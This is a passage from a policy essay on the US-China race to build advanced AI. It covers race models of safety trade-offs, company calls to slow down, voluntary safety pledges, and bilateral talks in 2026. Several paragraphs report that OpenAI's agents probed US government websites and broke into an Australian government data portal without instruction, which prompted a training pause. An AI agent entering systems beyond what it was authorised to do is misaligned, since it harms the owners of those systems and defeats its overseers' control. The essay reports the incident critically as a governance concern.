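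In the model, teams can also be safer when they know less about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. Two teams that know neither number will each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both numbers, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. More competitors also increase the risk. Five teams that know no one's capability would each choose a safety level of only 0.2.

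These percentages come from a model with one decision, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Rendall and colleagues agree that building AGI carelessly would be faster. Abiri disputes the general assumption that safety slows development, at least for regulation, and notes that companies often find clear rules easier to work with than uncertainty about what courts might punish. If careful work also makes a better product, real teams have less to gain from giving it up.

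Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether removing safety rules, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", would help anyone win it. The policy rests partly on the assumption that the extra speed produces a lasting lead. He doubts this because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country would be permanently giving up its safeguards for an advantage that disappears in months.

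This will not persuade anyone who expects a fast intelligence explosion, in which even a short lead could be decisive. Abiri also argues that China has its own version of the policy. In 2023 it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security checks and strict control of content. He admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. He sums up the contest by saying that the only way to win is not to play, which is almost what the computer concludes at the end of *WarGames*.

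### Companies in the governments' place

Governments own the machines in *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Golem XIV*. In reality, companies build the most advanced AI in both the United States and China, and they compete with other domestic companies as well as foreign ones. By the *AI 2027* team's count, the leading American company's closest rivals are other American companies rather than Chinese ones. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, the nearest rival gives a developer the strongest reason to cut safety. An agreement with China might therefore leave much of the pressure on American companies unchanged.

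Company leaders can also ask everyone to slow down, which powerful characters in the stories rarely do. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace worldwide in September 2026, and that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

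Amodei has changed his position considerably. In 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that in a second essay, in November 2026, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on models that fail safety requirements. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has moved in a similar direction. Also in November 2026, less than two years after his advertisement about the AI war, he warned against a "handover" of society to AI.

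In an assurance problem, a nervous competitor should want rules that apply to everyone, because it can then slow down without losing its place. Such rules may also suit a leading company that wants to hold back newcomers. Amodei partly answers that suspicion by saying his rules should apply mainly to the companies with the most advanced systems. A company gives up more by pausing than by publishing an essay, so a pause is better evidence of concern, although OpenAI's was also a response to its own failure to control its agents.

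Trump rejected the call to slow down, dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead. Forbin and his President have much the same disagreement in *Colossus*, but Forbin works for the President and has no competitors at home. Amodei can pause his own company's work, but OpenAI, Google and other companies can carry on.

### What the governments did in 2026

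On 29 September Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era. The order makes discussion of the race harder to follow, because American officials now use "SI" for everything from chatbots to software that picks out targets. When an official says the country must lead in super intelligence, a foreign government can't tell whether that means selling more software or building a machine that outthinks everyone.

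Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump on the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the agreement as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead.

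Officials met the six companies again on 3 December. In the White House statement that Sputnik quotes, the companies promise to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promise to publish a timetable for technical controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. No law requires any of this. The shared dates are useful if each company fears being the only one to slow down, but the promises don't cover any Chinese company.

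The two governments meanwhile talked more about AI than they had for years. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to new talks on AI safety. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. Former officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) thought the talks would also show Washington how far China had got. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, however, two hostile teams become less safe when they learn exactly how close they are, so the talks would need to reduce hostility as well as uncertainty.

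The warning channel addresses a danger that the stories mostly overlook. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems without anyone ordering it. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it isn't attacking. The question is practical because OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, points out that the channel will be of little use until the governments agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

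Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. This would go further than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA didn't find the agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no military limits. The Americans haven't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to the machine.

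Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump felt free to hold these talks because he was confident America was ahead. If so, the talks depend on his confidence, which one impressive Chinese model could shake. Chan called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has published any way to check the Shenzhen promise, so the promise gives each little reason to think the other is less likely to be racing.
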